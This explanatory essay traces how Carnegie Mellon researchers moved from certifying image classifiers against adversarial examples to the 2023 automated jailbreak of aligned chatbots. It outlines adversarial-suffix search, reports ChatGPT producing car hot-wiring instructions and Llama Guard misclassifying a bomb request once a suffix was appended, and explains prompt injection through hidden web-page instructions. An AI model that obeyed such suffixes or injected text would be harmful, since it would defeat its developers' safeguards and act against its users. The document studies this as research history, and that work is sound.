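# Why certified-robustness researchers at Carnegie Mellon turned to attacking aligned language models

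## What did these researchers work on before 2023, and what did they do next?

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. Between 2017 and 2021, two research groups at Carnegie Mellon University, one led by Zico Kolter and the other by Matt Fredrikson, developed some of the first working methods for this, mainly for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. In July 2023, Kolter, Fredrikson and four co-authors published an automated procedure for making chatbots answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse.

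### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Kolter's laboratory, LocusLab (2019), demonstrates this on its blog with a photograph of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. ResNet18, a common network that is right about 95% of the time on that collection, labels the photograph correctly. The blog's code then alters the picture in twenty small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each colour value to increase the network's error. It moves every value by 2/255 of the full colour range in that direction, but keeps each value within 8/255 of the original. The result still looks like the same frog. The network misclassifies all fifty pictures in the batch, and over the whole of CIFAR-10 the attack reduces its accuracy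 from 95% to 0%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave part of the explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks behave much like weighted sums, so changes too small to see individually add up when they all push the same way. If the weights have average size m, shifting each of n values by r can move the sum by r × m × n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so shifting each by 8/255 can move the sum by about 96 times the average weight size.

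The pictures that differ from the original by no more than 8/255 in any value form a set that researchers call a norm ball, with a radius of 8/255. The ball's shape depends on how one measures distance. The frog example uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and it lets an attacker make larger changes to fewer pixels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculated in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 levels, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand pixels by 8.

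A norm ball is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, know and aim for. In the usual threat model for images, the attacker may pick any point in the ball and aims for any wrong answer. The attacker also has white-box access, meaning full access to the network's internals, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. The ball stands in for the set of images that look the same to a person. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend this substitution in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* because arguably nobody can define the real notion precisely enough to prove anything about it.

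### Why tested defences kept failing

The obvious remedy is to train the model on attacked pictures, which is called adversarial training. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried it on handwritten digits, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Three years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea down as two nested problems:

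min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the model's parameters, S is the set of changes the threat model allows, and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The attacker picks the change in S that maximizes the loss, and the trainer picks the θ that minimizes that maximum. If the maximum is small, no allowed attack can succeed. It is too hard to compute exactly for large networks, so Mądry and colleagues estimated it with the same kind of step-by-step search that LocusLab later ran on the frog. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. They conjectured, with considerable experimental evidence but no proof, that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

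That conjecture held up better than most of the field's defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers reported white-box robustness without a proof. Seven seemed robust largely because their gradients were of no use to an attacker, although adversarial examples still existed. Some, for instance, cleaned up each picture with an operation that has no usable derivative. Since the cleaned picture closely resembles the original, Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as though the cleaning step did nothing, and the attack worked again. An attack designed for the particular defence it faces is called an adaptive attack. Their adaptive attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one in part. The adversarial training of Mądry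 and colleagues still had 47% accuracy afterwards, close to the figure in the original paper.

Testing has a built-in weakness because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) described the field's recent history as an "arms race" and called the situation "untenable", because being fooled even once could have serious consequences. They wanted classifiers with a guarantee that would hold even if the attacker knew everything about the model.

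### Certificates

The guarantee they had in mind is a certificate: a proof that no input within a given norm ball changes the model's answer. Write F(x) for the label that model F gives to input x. A certificate at x with radius r is a proof that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), Leino, Wang and Fredrikson call this property local robustness because it concerns one input at a time. No useful classifier can have it at every input, since some inputs always lie right beside the boundary between two labels.

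A certificate proves that a network's label will stay the same under any change to the input within a given norm ball. The label itself may still be wrong, as when a network labels a frog as a truck. An input without a certificate may still be safe, because most methods compute a cautious bound on the worst an attacker could do, and the bound can be too pessimistic. In a toy problem on the LocusLab blog, the method certified eight of twelve points in a plane. No method could have certified three of the others, because a decision boundary ran through their norm balls. The last was safe, but the bound was too loose to prove it.

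Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which Fredrikson's group calls verified robust accuracy. It is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and has a certificate for at a given radius. One classifier that Cohen and colleagues built for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Their method, randomized smoothing, takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the picture, so its certificates depend on sampling and have a very small chance of being wrong. Apart from that chance of error, no attack within the radius can push accuracy below 49%. Accuracy measured against known attacks is only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

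### Chatbots that refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of internet text, much of it objectionable. At that stage, it may continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe, so developers train it further. They typically show it sample conversations, including polite refusals, and then collect judgments about which of two candidate answers is better, either from people or from another model that follows written rules. More training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) call the resulting model "aligned", by which they mean only that it has been trained not to produce harmful content. They also describe this training as an after-the-fact repair to a model that can already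 produce such content.

A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People devised the early ones themselves, by inventing scenarios that got the model to comply. Zou and colleagues automated the work with a program that searches for a string of text to append to the request. The string can be gibberish and does not need to go unnoticed, so the norm ball, which represents changes too small to notice, does not directly carry over.

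### The two groups

Kolter came to Carnegie Mellon in 2012, after a doctorate at Stanford and two years at MIT. In L4DC's *Zico Kolter*, a biography he wrote as an assistant professor, he said his group worked on machine learning, optimization and control, and that the Bosch Center for AI, the German engineering company's research arm, helped fund much of the work. Optimization suited the study of certificates because it finds the best or worst case under constraints, and a certificate is a statement about a worst case. Kolter's student Eric Wong did most of the early work. According to Siebel Scholars' *Eric Wong*, he began working with Kolter in 2012 on the energies of molecules, worked on software security over the same years, and interned at Bosch as a doctoral student to bring robustness methods to cameras and fuel injection controllers. Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld wrote the randomized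 smoothing paper with Kolter.

Fredrikson's background is in computer security and formal methods, the techniques for proving that software behaves as specified. *Matt Fredrikson*, a bibliography of his papers, lists 2021 papers on privacy in Android, software libraries for networked household devices, and provable safety for neural networks. Klas Leino and Zifan Wang were his main collaborators on certifying image classifiers. The networks they built with him have an extra output meaning "cannot certify", so a network gives an ordinary label only when it can also prove that the label is stable.

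Both groups had attacked models before. In the Bosch Center for AI profile *Zico Kolter*, Kolter listed both provably robust classifiers and "new attacks on deep learning methods" in physical settings as his research. Fredrikson and colleagues found weaknesses in image classifiers in 2020, according to *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Carnegie Mellon University's press announcement of the 2023 attack. The announcement also lists Andy Zou, the first author in 2023, as a doctoral student at the university and Wang as an alumnus. Wang had by then moved to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The other two authors, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, worked at Google DeepMind. Carlini had helped break the seven defences in 2018.

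### From 2017 to July 2023

- June 2017: Mądry and colleagues, at MIT, publish their form of adversarial training.
- November 2017: Wong and Kolter release the first version of their method for training provably robust networks.
- February 2018: Athalye and colleagues break seven untested-by-proof defences, six of them completely.
- May 2018: Kolter's laboratory, in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), lowers the provable error bound on CIFAR from 80% to 36.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.
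- December 2018: Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial at the NeurIPS conference, put the emphasis on formal guarantees.
- February 2019: Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter prove a tight guarantee for randomized smoothing and apply it to ImageNet.
- July 2020: LocusLab posts work on learning sets of real-world image changes from data.
- 2020: Wong completes his doctorate.
- February 2021: Leino, Wang and Fredrikson publish their self-certifying networks.
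- April 2023: Kolter and three co-authors present a paper on adversarial robustness at AISTATS, a statistics and machine learning conference, as the bibliography dblp records.
- July 2023: Zou and colleagues publish the attack on aligned language models.

### Did they turn?

Carnegie Mellon University's profile of Zico Kolter credits him with the first methods for creating deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, meaning that certain attacks can be proven to fail. It also credits him with showing in 2023 that automated optimization could get past the safeguards of language models.

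"Turned" may be the wrong word, because attacking a model and certifying its robustness have much in common. Both address the inner problem in Mądry's formula. An attack finds a loss that the attacker can reach, while a certificate proves an upper limit on the loss any attacker can reach. Someone who has spent years on one already understands a good part of the other. The evidence for a turn in how Kolter describes his group is weak, since it is only a change of wording on a web page. His older biography mentions methods for training "provably robust" systems, while on his present website he writes of "assessing and improving" robustness.

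Some of the researchers kept working on certification, which is the clearest problem with saying that they "turned" to attacks. In October 2023, three months after the attack appeared, Fredrikson, Leino and Wang published a paper with Mangal and others arguing that certificates for norm balls still have practical value. It cites the chatbot attack as one reason to care about robustness. Wang had also worked on a certification method in 2021 and on the attack itself. Kolter was not an author of the October paper, so "turned" may describe his group better than Fredrikson's.

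## What reasons have the researchers themselves given?

The researchers' reasons appear in the attack paper, a few talks and some interviews, and most come from Kolter. The dates of these statements matter because Kolter and Fredrikson later founded Gray Swan, a company that sells protection against attacks like their own, and people tend to make a decision look more deliberate than it was when they explain it after it has succeeded.

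### Before the attack

Nicholas Carlini argued for a change of research subject a year before he joined the others on the attack paper. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) compared the enormous progress of image generators since 2014 with the robustness of classifiers, which had barely improved since 2013. He pointed out that cryptographers had developed a nearly perfect cipher in less than six years, while his own field was still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. He listed three things the field might want to improve: general robustness, robustness against the worst case, and robustness against practical attacks. He wrote "we still have a chance!" only beside practical attacks, and he asked for more attacks and defences on systems that people use.

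An attack on ChatGPT fits that request well. But Carlini had built much of his work on breaking other people's defences, so his slides are better evidence of why he worked on the 2023 paper than of why Kolter or Fredrikson did. He also told his audience that certified robustness on ImageNet was the result that had surprised him most, so he wasn't complaining about certificates.

Kolter was still defending worst-case robustness as a goal in February 2023, when he opened a new conference on trustworthy machine learning with a look back at five years of the field. *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023), a blog post by the AI company Arthur, whose researchers attended, describes part of the talk. Kolter said he had often heard the argument that researchers should stop defining robustness by the worst case and define it by what practitioners care about, such as coping with unfamiliar data. He then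 showed the field's standard example, a picture of a pig that a classifier mistakes for an airplane. He argued that if a machine fails at something so basic, even under attack, researchers should try to make it succeed. The post's author was not persuaded and wondered whether machines needed to match people at this task.

ChatGPT was already public by then, and the attack paper came out five months later. If Kolter turned to language models because he was disappointed with image defences, he had not yet given up on worst-case robustness. The attack reflects the same thinking, since it searches for the worst input an adversary could supply.

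### The paper of July 2023

In the introduction to the attack paper, Zou and colleagues wrote that the best defences against adversarial examples are "almost never used in practice". They cited adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues, randomized smoothing from Kolter's group, and self-certifying networks from Fredrikson's, so Kolter, Fredrikson and Wang were judging some of their own work.

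The researchers gave three reasons for turning to attacks. The defences take too much computing, make a model substantially worse on ordinary inputs, and usually stop only a narrowly defined attacker, such as one whose changes to an input stay inside a norm ball.

Based on this history, they warned that if attacks on language models follow the same course as attacks on image classifiers, developers who train a finished model to refuse harmful requests may be starting another arms race like the one that defenders of image classifiers never won. They recommended that researchers consider "rigorous wholesale alternatives" to this approach, which suggests that they had not lost interest in rigour.

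The passage explains why nobody adopted the image defences and why chatbot developers should worry. It does not explain why these researchers changed subject, since someone could agree with all of it and still go on certifying classifiers. A plainer motive appears a little earlier in the same introduction, where they note that previous attempts to automate jailbreaks had mostly disappointed. One of the failures they cited was from a paper that Carlini had led that same year. The technical problem was therefore unsolved, and it required a skill both groups already had, which was searching for an input that makes a model fail.

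Kolter's public statements that summer give little sign of a break with his past work. His abstract for a workshop talk on the attack, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, describes the method, its surprising success against commercial chatbots, and what it might mean for the robustness of language models. The conference programme also lists him as giving the *Opening Remarks* (Kolter, 2023) at a workshop on the formal verification of machine learning, the wider field to which certificates belong. Fredrikson and Wang, with Mangal and other colleagues, defended norm-ball certificates that October.

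### Kolter's talk of December 2023

Kolter gave a much fuller account on 9 December in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Kolter, 2023). He opened by saying that he had worked on adversarial attacks for quite a while and "thought I was finally out", until they pulled him back in. The line is a joke on *The Godfather Part III*, and he can't have meant it quite literally, since he had given the February keynote and presented a robustness paper in April. Still, it suggests that he thought he was leaving the subject before language models brought him back.

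He then asked ChatGPT for a tutorial on hot-wiring a car, and it refused. When he added a string of near-gibberish to the request, it wrote the tutorial.

Kolter conceded that the weakness did not matter very much in chatbots, because the internet already has worse things on it. It might become serious in itself in much more capable models, but he worried mainly about systems that were already appearing, in which a language model processes material from strangers. If a user asks a model to summarize a web page and someone has hidden instructions in the page, the model may follow them, which is called prompt injection. Kolter compared this to running untrusted code on a computer, because the words a model reads act as instructions that it carries out.

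Kolter gave the example of Llama Guard, a language model Meta had just released to judge whether a conversation is safe. On the day of the release, his team ran their search against it and found a string that made it classify a bomb-making request as safe. He said the same string worked on anything else. He granted that Meta had not designed the tool to withstand such attacks, but he found it odd to have a moderation system that depends on people admitting what they intend to do.

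This reason for working on language models does not depend on how well certificates had worked, because even a perfect certificate for an image classifier would not have protected Llama Guard.

Kolter also discussed the image work, more harshly than in July. He said that he and others had spent ten years on the problem and that he was "quite confident" they had made little or no progress. He explained that the defences fail in the sense that they reduce a model's performance so much that nobody accepts the trade-off. He suspected that chatbot makers had run into the same difficulty. About two months earlier, his group's attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT, which would begin an answer and then withdraw it. Kolter guessed, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had added a moderation model and then removed it because it got in the way of ordinary users.

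He saw the question as partly economic. He thought a chatbot was probably not worth the cost of defending, but that systems that read untrusted data deserved heavy investment. He thought researchers "shouldn't give up on this yet".

### Looking back from 2024 and 2025

Zou, Wang and their four co-authors gave their reasons in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account on Gray Swan's website. They wrote that researchers had studied attacks on image classifiers for at least ten years, but the weakness was no "crucial blocker" to the use of AI because few deployed models let users choose the input directly. "All of this changed" once millions of people could type whatever they liked into a language model. Developers had added safeguards, but the models still used the same kinds of architecture that researchers already knew how to fool, so it was natural to ask whether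 the safeguards would hold.

According to the 2023 paper, image defences went unused because they had too many drawbacks and protected too little. According to the website, the attacks they guarded against hardly mattered in practice. Both can be true, since few people will accept serious drawbacks to stop an attack that almost nobody can carry out. But the difference matters for explaining why these researchers turned to language models. Better certificates might have kept them on images if the defences' drawbacks were the obstacle, but would not have helped if the trouble was that image classifiers gave attackers so few opportunities.

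Carlini (2024) told alignment researchers much the same about the threat in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He showed them a photograph of a tabby cat that, after a few invisible changes, a classifier labels as guacamole with 99% confidence. He said this was "not a real threat", because nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole. It had mattered as a simple case of a general weakness, he argued, and after more than nine thousand papers the field had made very limited progress even on that case. As an example, he took a defence that a leading security conference had published that year, which was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures. When he changed one character in the code of the designers' own attack, accuracy under attack fell to 5%. Alex Robey, a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon, also told Communications of the ACM that he had seen no significant breakthrough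 on adversarial images in five years.

Kolter wanted researchers to invest in defending language models, but Carlini urged his audience to pick problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples. Carlini's example also provides little evidence about certificates, since the defence he broke had no valid proof.

By October 2024 Kolter had become more hopeful. In the abstract of his talk *AI Safety and Robustness* (2024), he called such attacks historically "extremely hard to prevent" but reported substantial recent improvements in language models. In February 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who works on keeping AI systems under control, interviewed him in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025). Kolter described three dangers: outsiders who manipulate someone else's AI system, users who deliberately misuse one, and AI that escapes human control. He said that he worked mostly on the first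 two, and that loss of control had long seemed "very hypothetical" to him but was becoming more tangible.

Kolter's own concern was closer to ordinary computer security than to the fear of an AI takeover that a paper about "aligned" models might suggest. He called prompt injection "the single blocker" to the widespread use of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. By contrast, the researchers said the image attacks had not blocked anything.

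### The keynote of 2025

Kolter gave his most systematic explanation in a keynote at ICLR, the machine learning conference. In the advance abstract, *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems* (Kolter, 2025), he promised a talk on new defences for language models. According to an attendee's notes, he spoke instead about how academic research comes to have an impact, and was candid about what had gone wrong. He divided his group's previous ten years into four phases: optimization inside neural networks, certified robustness, experiments on how deep learning works, and AI safety.

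Kolter's optimization phase grew out of his training in the subject. His group designed networks that solve an optimization problem as one of their layers, and later networks that apply a single layer repeatedly. These saved memory but took about twice as long to run. Companies had memory to spare but were short of computing time, so they used other designs.

According to the attendee's notes, certified robustness ended similarly. The guarantees covered only tiny changes, the classifiers lost a good deal of accuracy, and companies preferred models that performed well. The attendee also wrote that researchers had been working on a toy problem and had not managed to solve even that, though the phrasing may be the attendee's rather than Kolter's. In February 2023, by contrast, another listener heard Kolter defend the misclassified pig as a problem worth solving.

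Kolter placed a period of experiments, beginning around 2020, between his work on certificates and his work on AI safety. If that is right, his group had shifted much of its attention away from certificates well before it attacked a chatbot, and its reason for leaving certificates may differ from its reason for taking up language models. For the later move, the notes describe a situation in 2022 in which AI was becoming capable faster than expected and too few people were working on its safety.

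The real sequence was messier than four phases in ten years, as the robustness paper of April 2023 shows. Kolter seems to have been wary of too much neatness. In the same talk he told students not to worry if their research didn't look strategic, because good ideas often come by chance.

### The founders in 2026

By June 2026, when Kolter and Fredrikson appeared on Latent Space, a podcast for software engineers, their account barely mentioned the turn to attacks. In the episode, *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Fredrikson said that Gray Swan had grown out of more than a decade in which the two of them studied vulnerabilities in deep learning, how to test for them and how to make models more robust. This is partly true, since both groups had attacked models before 2023. But a founder would naturally describe a security company's origins this way, and the description leaves out that much of the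 groups' best-known earlier work consisted of proofs.

Fredrikson's memories of his earlier career are better evidence. He had worked on code whose security an algorithm could formally check. Very few companies used such methods, he said, because a program could take 10 or 20 times longer to write that way than in an ordinary language. His account closely resembles the 2023 paper's complaint about image defences. In both cases, a guarantee was available but hardly anyone would accept the drawbacks of getting it. He now hoped that AI agents would take over the tedious part of writing such code.

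Kolter called provable protection against prompt injection "a good goal" but said the field would probably not reach it soon, just as programmers would not soon write software without bugs. He also gave a reason for urgency that had not applied to image classifiers: everyone now uses the same few models, so a single weakness can expose all their users at once.

### Four explanations

The researchers' accounts suggest four explanations for the turn, and the rise of language models has the most direct support. The six authors give this reason explicitly on Gray Swan's website, and Kolter gave versions of it in 2023 and 2025. All of these statements came after the attack had succeeded, and they may be self-serving because Gray Swan's business depends on customers believing them. The best evidence against that suspicion is Kolter's December 2023 talk. Someone interested only in selling a product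 would not have told his audience that a jailbroken chatbot was no great problem and that defending one was probably not worth the money.

The researchers said as early as July 2023 that nobody used the defences, and Kolter later called the whole effort on images a failure. The claim that stalled certificates led them to attack language models is an inference from these statements. It also combines two separate complaints, that the certificates stopped improving and that nobody used them, even though a method can keep improving without being adopted.

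Only the notes on the 2025 keynote mention computing power directly. Kolter says that by 2020 universities could no longer compete with companies at building the largest models, so his group began to study how such models behave. That explains the experimental phase better than it explains the attack. Zou and colleagues ran their search on freely available models, so the attack relied on open models, but this doesn't show that those models prompted it. Kolter and Zou also talked about choosing projects by interest and feasibility when they discussed the attack on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Universal Jailbreaks with Zico Kolter, Andy Zou, and Asher Trockman*. An attack that a university laboratory could run would have met both criteria.

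The idea that personnel changes contributed to the shift is only an inference. Wong had finished his doctorate, Zou had arrived, Wang had gone to the Center for AI Safety, and Carlini brought years of experience in breaking defences. Some of this probably mattered, but in these accounts neither Kolter nor Fredrikson gives a colleague's arrival or departure as a reason for the change.

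## How far had certificates for image classifiers got, and had progress stopped?

Kolter was speaking of defences in general when he said in December 2023 that ten years of work on adversarial images had brought little or no progress. Progress on certificates is easier to measure than progress on most defences, because certified accuracy does not fall when somebody invents a better attack. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon developed three ways of producing certificates between 2017 and 2021.

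### The convex outer bound

An image classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. If an attacker may choose any picture in a norm ball, the scores the attacker can produce form a set, and the original label is safe if it has the highest score everywhere in that set. This set has a complicated shape. Checking it exactly is NP-complete, as Mangal and colleagues point out, so exact methods become too slow on large networks. Wong and Kolter therefore enclosed the set in a simpler shape and checked that instead.

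The complications come from an operation called a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network contains thousands of them. Suppose the attacker can push the number entering one ReLU anywhere between −1 and 3. On a graph, the possible outputs follow a bent line that stays at 0 until the input reaches 0 and then climbs to 3. Wong and Kolter replaced the bent line with the triangle whose corners are its two ends and its bend. At an input of 0 the real ReLU produces exactly 0, while the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. For an input ẑ between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the triangle contains every output z with

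z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and (u − l)z ≤ u(ẑ − l).

If l and u are both positive or both negative, the line has no bend in it and the method loses nothing.

Replacing every ReLU with a triangle enlarges the set of reachable scores into a convex set, which has no dents or holes. The larger set contains every score the attacker can produce, along with some that no picture produces. For each rival label, researchers then find the point in the larger set where it does best against the original label. If the original label scores higher at all of these points, it scores higher throughout the real set and the proof is complete. If it does not, the test is inconclusive, because the point where it fails may not correspond to any picture.

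This search is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, but solving one for every picture and every rival label would take far too long. Kolter's training in optimization helped him and Wong avoid this. Every linear program has a companion called its dual, and any permissible solution to the dual, even a poor one, gives a guaranteed limit on the answer to the original problem. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has almost the same form as the backward pass that computes gradients during training, so one backward pass yields a valid limit. They found l and u for each ReLU in the same way, layer by layer. Since they could also compute gradients of the limit, they could train a network to be easy to certify.

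They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an attacker who could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its full range. An ordinary network got 1.07% of unaltered digits wrong and 81.68% of attacked ones. Their network got 1.80% of unaltered digits wrong, and they proved that no attack within that limit could push the error above 5.82%. The best attack they tried reached 4.11%, so the bound was fairly close to the true worst-case error. The only comparable bound from another group was 35%.

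But training a very small network took five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training. The method also had to send a separate signal through the network for every value in the input, which Wong and Kolter called completely infeasible for ImageNet.

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, they and two colleagues at Bosch estimated the sums that took longest to compute from a few dozen random samples, so that computation grew in proportion to the size of the network instead of its square. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a single network reached a certified accuracy of 53.9%. A cascade, in which each network handles only the pictures that earlier ones could not certify, reached 63.6%.

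The results were much worse at 8/255, the radius of the frog attack. The cascade's certified accuracy was 29%, and it misclassified 71% of unaltered pictures. Adversarial training, which provides no guarantee of robustness, kept about 47% accuracy under attack at the same radius. Wong, Kolter and their colleagues attributed this to a side effect of their training method, which penalized large weights so heavily that many fell to exactly zero, leaving part of the network unused. In a footnote, they acknowledged the irony of putting "scaling" in the title of a paper whose experiments did not go beyond CIFAR-10.

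### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on pictures with random noise added. To classify a picture, they ran the classifier on many noisy copies of it and took the most common answer. This method did not require analysing the network.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and pB the share that get the runner-up. The answer then cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

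R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ is 0.5 and the votes split 99% to 1%, R is 0.25 × 4.65, about 1.16.

To see why this works, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the picture. An attacker who alters the picture moves the cloud, but the old and new clouds overlap, so many of the votes stay the same. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would lose the most votes from a given move. With two labels, they showed, it is one whose boundary is a flat wall at right angles to the direction of the move. For that classifier one can calculate the remaining share exactly:

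Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move. In the example, a move of 1.0 cuts the winning share from 99% to about 63%, and a move of 1.16 brings it down to half. Since no classifier can do worse, the guarantee holds for a network of any size or design. They also proved that nobody can improve on the formula without knowing more about the classifier than its vote shares.

A radius of 1.16 is small for a large picture. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by 1.16 divided by the square root of 150,528, which is about 0.003 of the full range, or roughly three quarters of one brightness step out of 255.

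Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its share, accepting a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, and they tested only 500. An answer without a certificate needed 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

Sampling also limits the radius one can prove. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the true share may be below 100%, so the largest provable radius is a little under 4σ. A classifier with σ of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 29% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 2.0. More noise raises this limit but hides more of the picture. With σ of 1.0, Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 3.0, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44%, from 67% with σ of 0.25.

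Smoothing brought certificates to ImageNet because it reduced an unsolved problem to classifying noisy pictures, which researchers were already getting better at rapidly for other reasons. The smoothing formula cannot be improved, so certifying more pictures requires classifying noisy ones more accurately.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. If a network's constant is low, an attacker who changes the input slightly can't change the network's scores much. Leino and colleagues used this to create a certificate that takes almost no computation.

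Suppose a network scores a picture at 5.0 for "frog" and 3.0 for "truck", and that neither score can change by more than 5 for each unit of ℓ2 distance. Within a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, each score can change by at most about 0.7. The gap of 2.0 between them can therefore shrink by at most about 1.4, so the label stays "frog".

In general, if the network prefers label j, and K is the limit on each score's rate of change, the strongest score that any rival could effectively reach is

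y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all labels i other than j,

where ε is the radius. This is the score of the network's extra "cannot certify" output. During training, Leino and colleagues counted that output as a wrong answer every time, so the network learned to make its preferred label win by a provable margin.

To find K, they multiplied the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. Earlier researchers had found that this method made K too large to be useful on ordinary networks, and Leino and colleagues confirmed this with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, whose K was above ten million. Their own training method reduced K to at most 15.8. They also proved that if a set of points can be certified with limits tailored to each point, some other network exists whose single overall limit certifies them all.

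On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 36/255, Leino and colleagues' network had a certified accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier method without sampling. Smoothing reached 64.2% but took more than ten hours to certify all 10,000 test pictures. The convex outer bound took about 42 minutes, and Leino and colleagues' method took 0.4 seconds.

Their network was less accurate than ordinary ones, classifying 77% of unaltered pictures correctly instead of about 95%. The layer-by-layer product works well for the ℓ2 norm but is too loose for ℓ∞, so this method could not replace the convex outer bound for ℓ∞.

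### Did the scores stop rising?

Certified accuracies are comparable only for the same radius, norm and images, so the table groups the main results by these. "Deterministic" certificates have no chance of error, unlike those from smoothing.

| Pictures and radius | Year | Method | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | early 2018 | best earlier bound | 20% | – |
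| | May 2018 | convex outer bound, one network | 53.9% | 68.3% |
| | May 2018 | convex outer bound, cascade | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 2018 | convex outer bound | 50.9% | 60.1% |
| | 2019 | smoothing | 64.2% | 74.1% |
| | 2020 | best earlier Lipschitz method | 51.3% | 65.7% |
| | 2021 | Leino and colleagues | 58.4% | 77.0% |
| | January 2023 | best deterministic methods | about 60% | – |
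| ImageNet, ℓ2, 0.5 | 2019 | smoothing | 49% | 67% |
| | 2022 | smoothing with a diffusion model | 71% | – |

The best evidence of a plateau comes from inside Fredrikson's group. In January 2023, Leino wrote in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that the best deterministic methods had "remained at approximately 60%" on CIFAR-10. His own method had reached 58.4% two years earlier. He listed several newer methods, including one by Kolter and Asher Trockman, but none had changed the figure much. So anyone in either group who looked only at deterministic certificates on CIFAR-10 in early 2023 had good reason to think progress had stalled.

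Smoothing, however, was still improving. In June 2022 Carlini, Kolter and several co-authors published *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They put a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, in front of an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, which is what smoothing needs, and the researchers did not have to train either part specially. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 rose to 71%, from 49% in 2019. This is evidence against the idea that certificates had stopped improving by the time these researchers turned to chatbots, and Kolter was one of the people who had improved them.

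The deterministic plateau didn't last either. Also in January 2023, Kai Hu, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Leino and Fredrikson released the first version of a paper on certifying ImageNet classifiers with Lipschitz bounds. The main obstacle had been depth. The method multiplies the limits for all the layers, so small errors compound. If each limit is 10% too high, the product for twenty layers is nearly seven times too high. Deep networks usually rely on residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input, and the standard limits for these blocks are loose. Hu and his co-authors simplified the blocks to compute a tight limit, though this made each block less expressive. Mangal and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that paper, described the resulting ImageNet certificates only as non-trivial.

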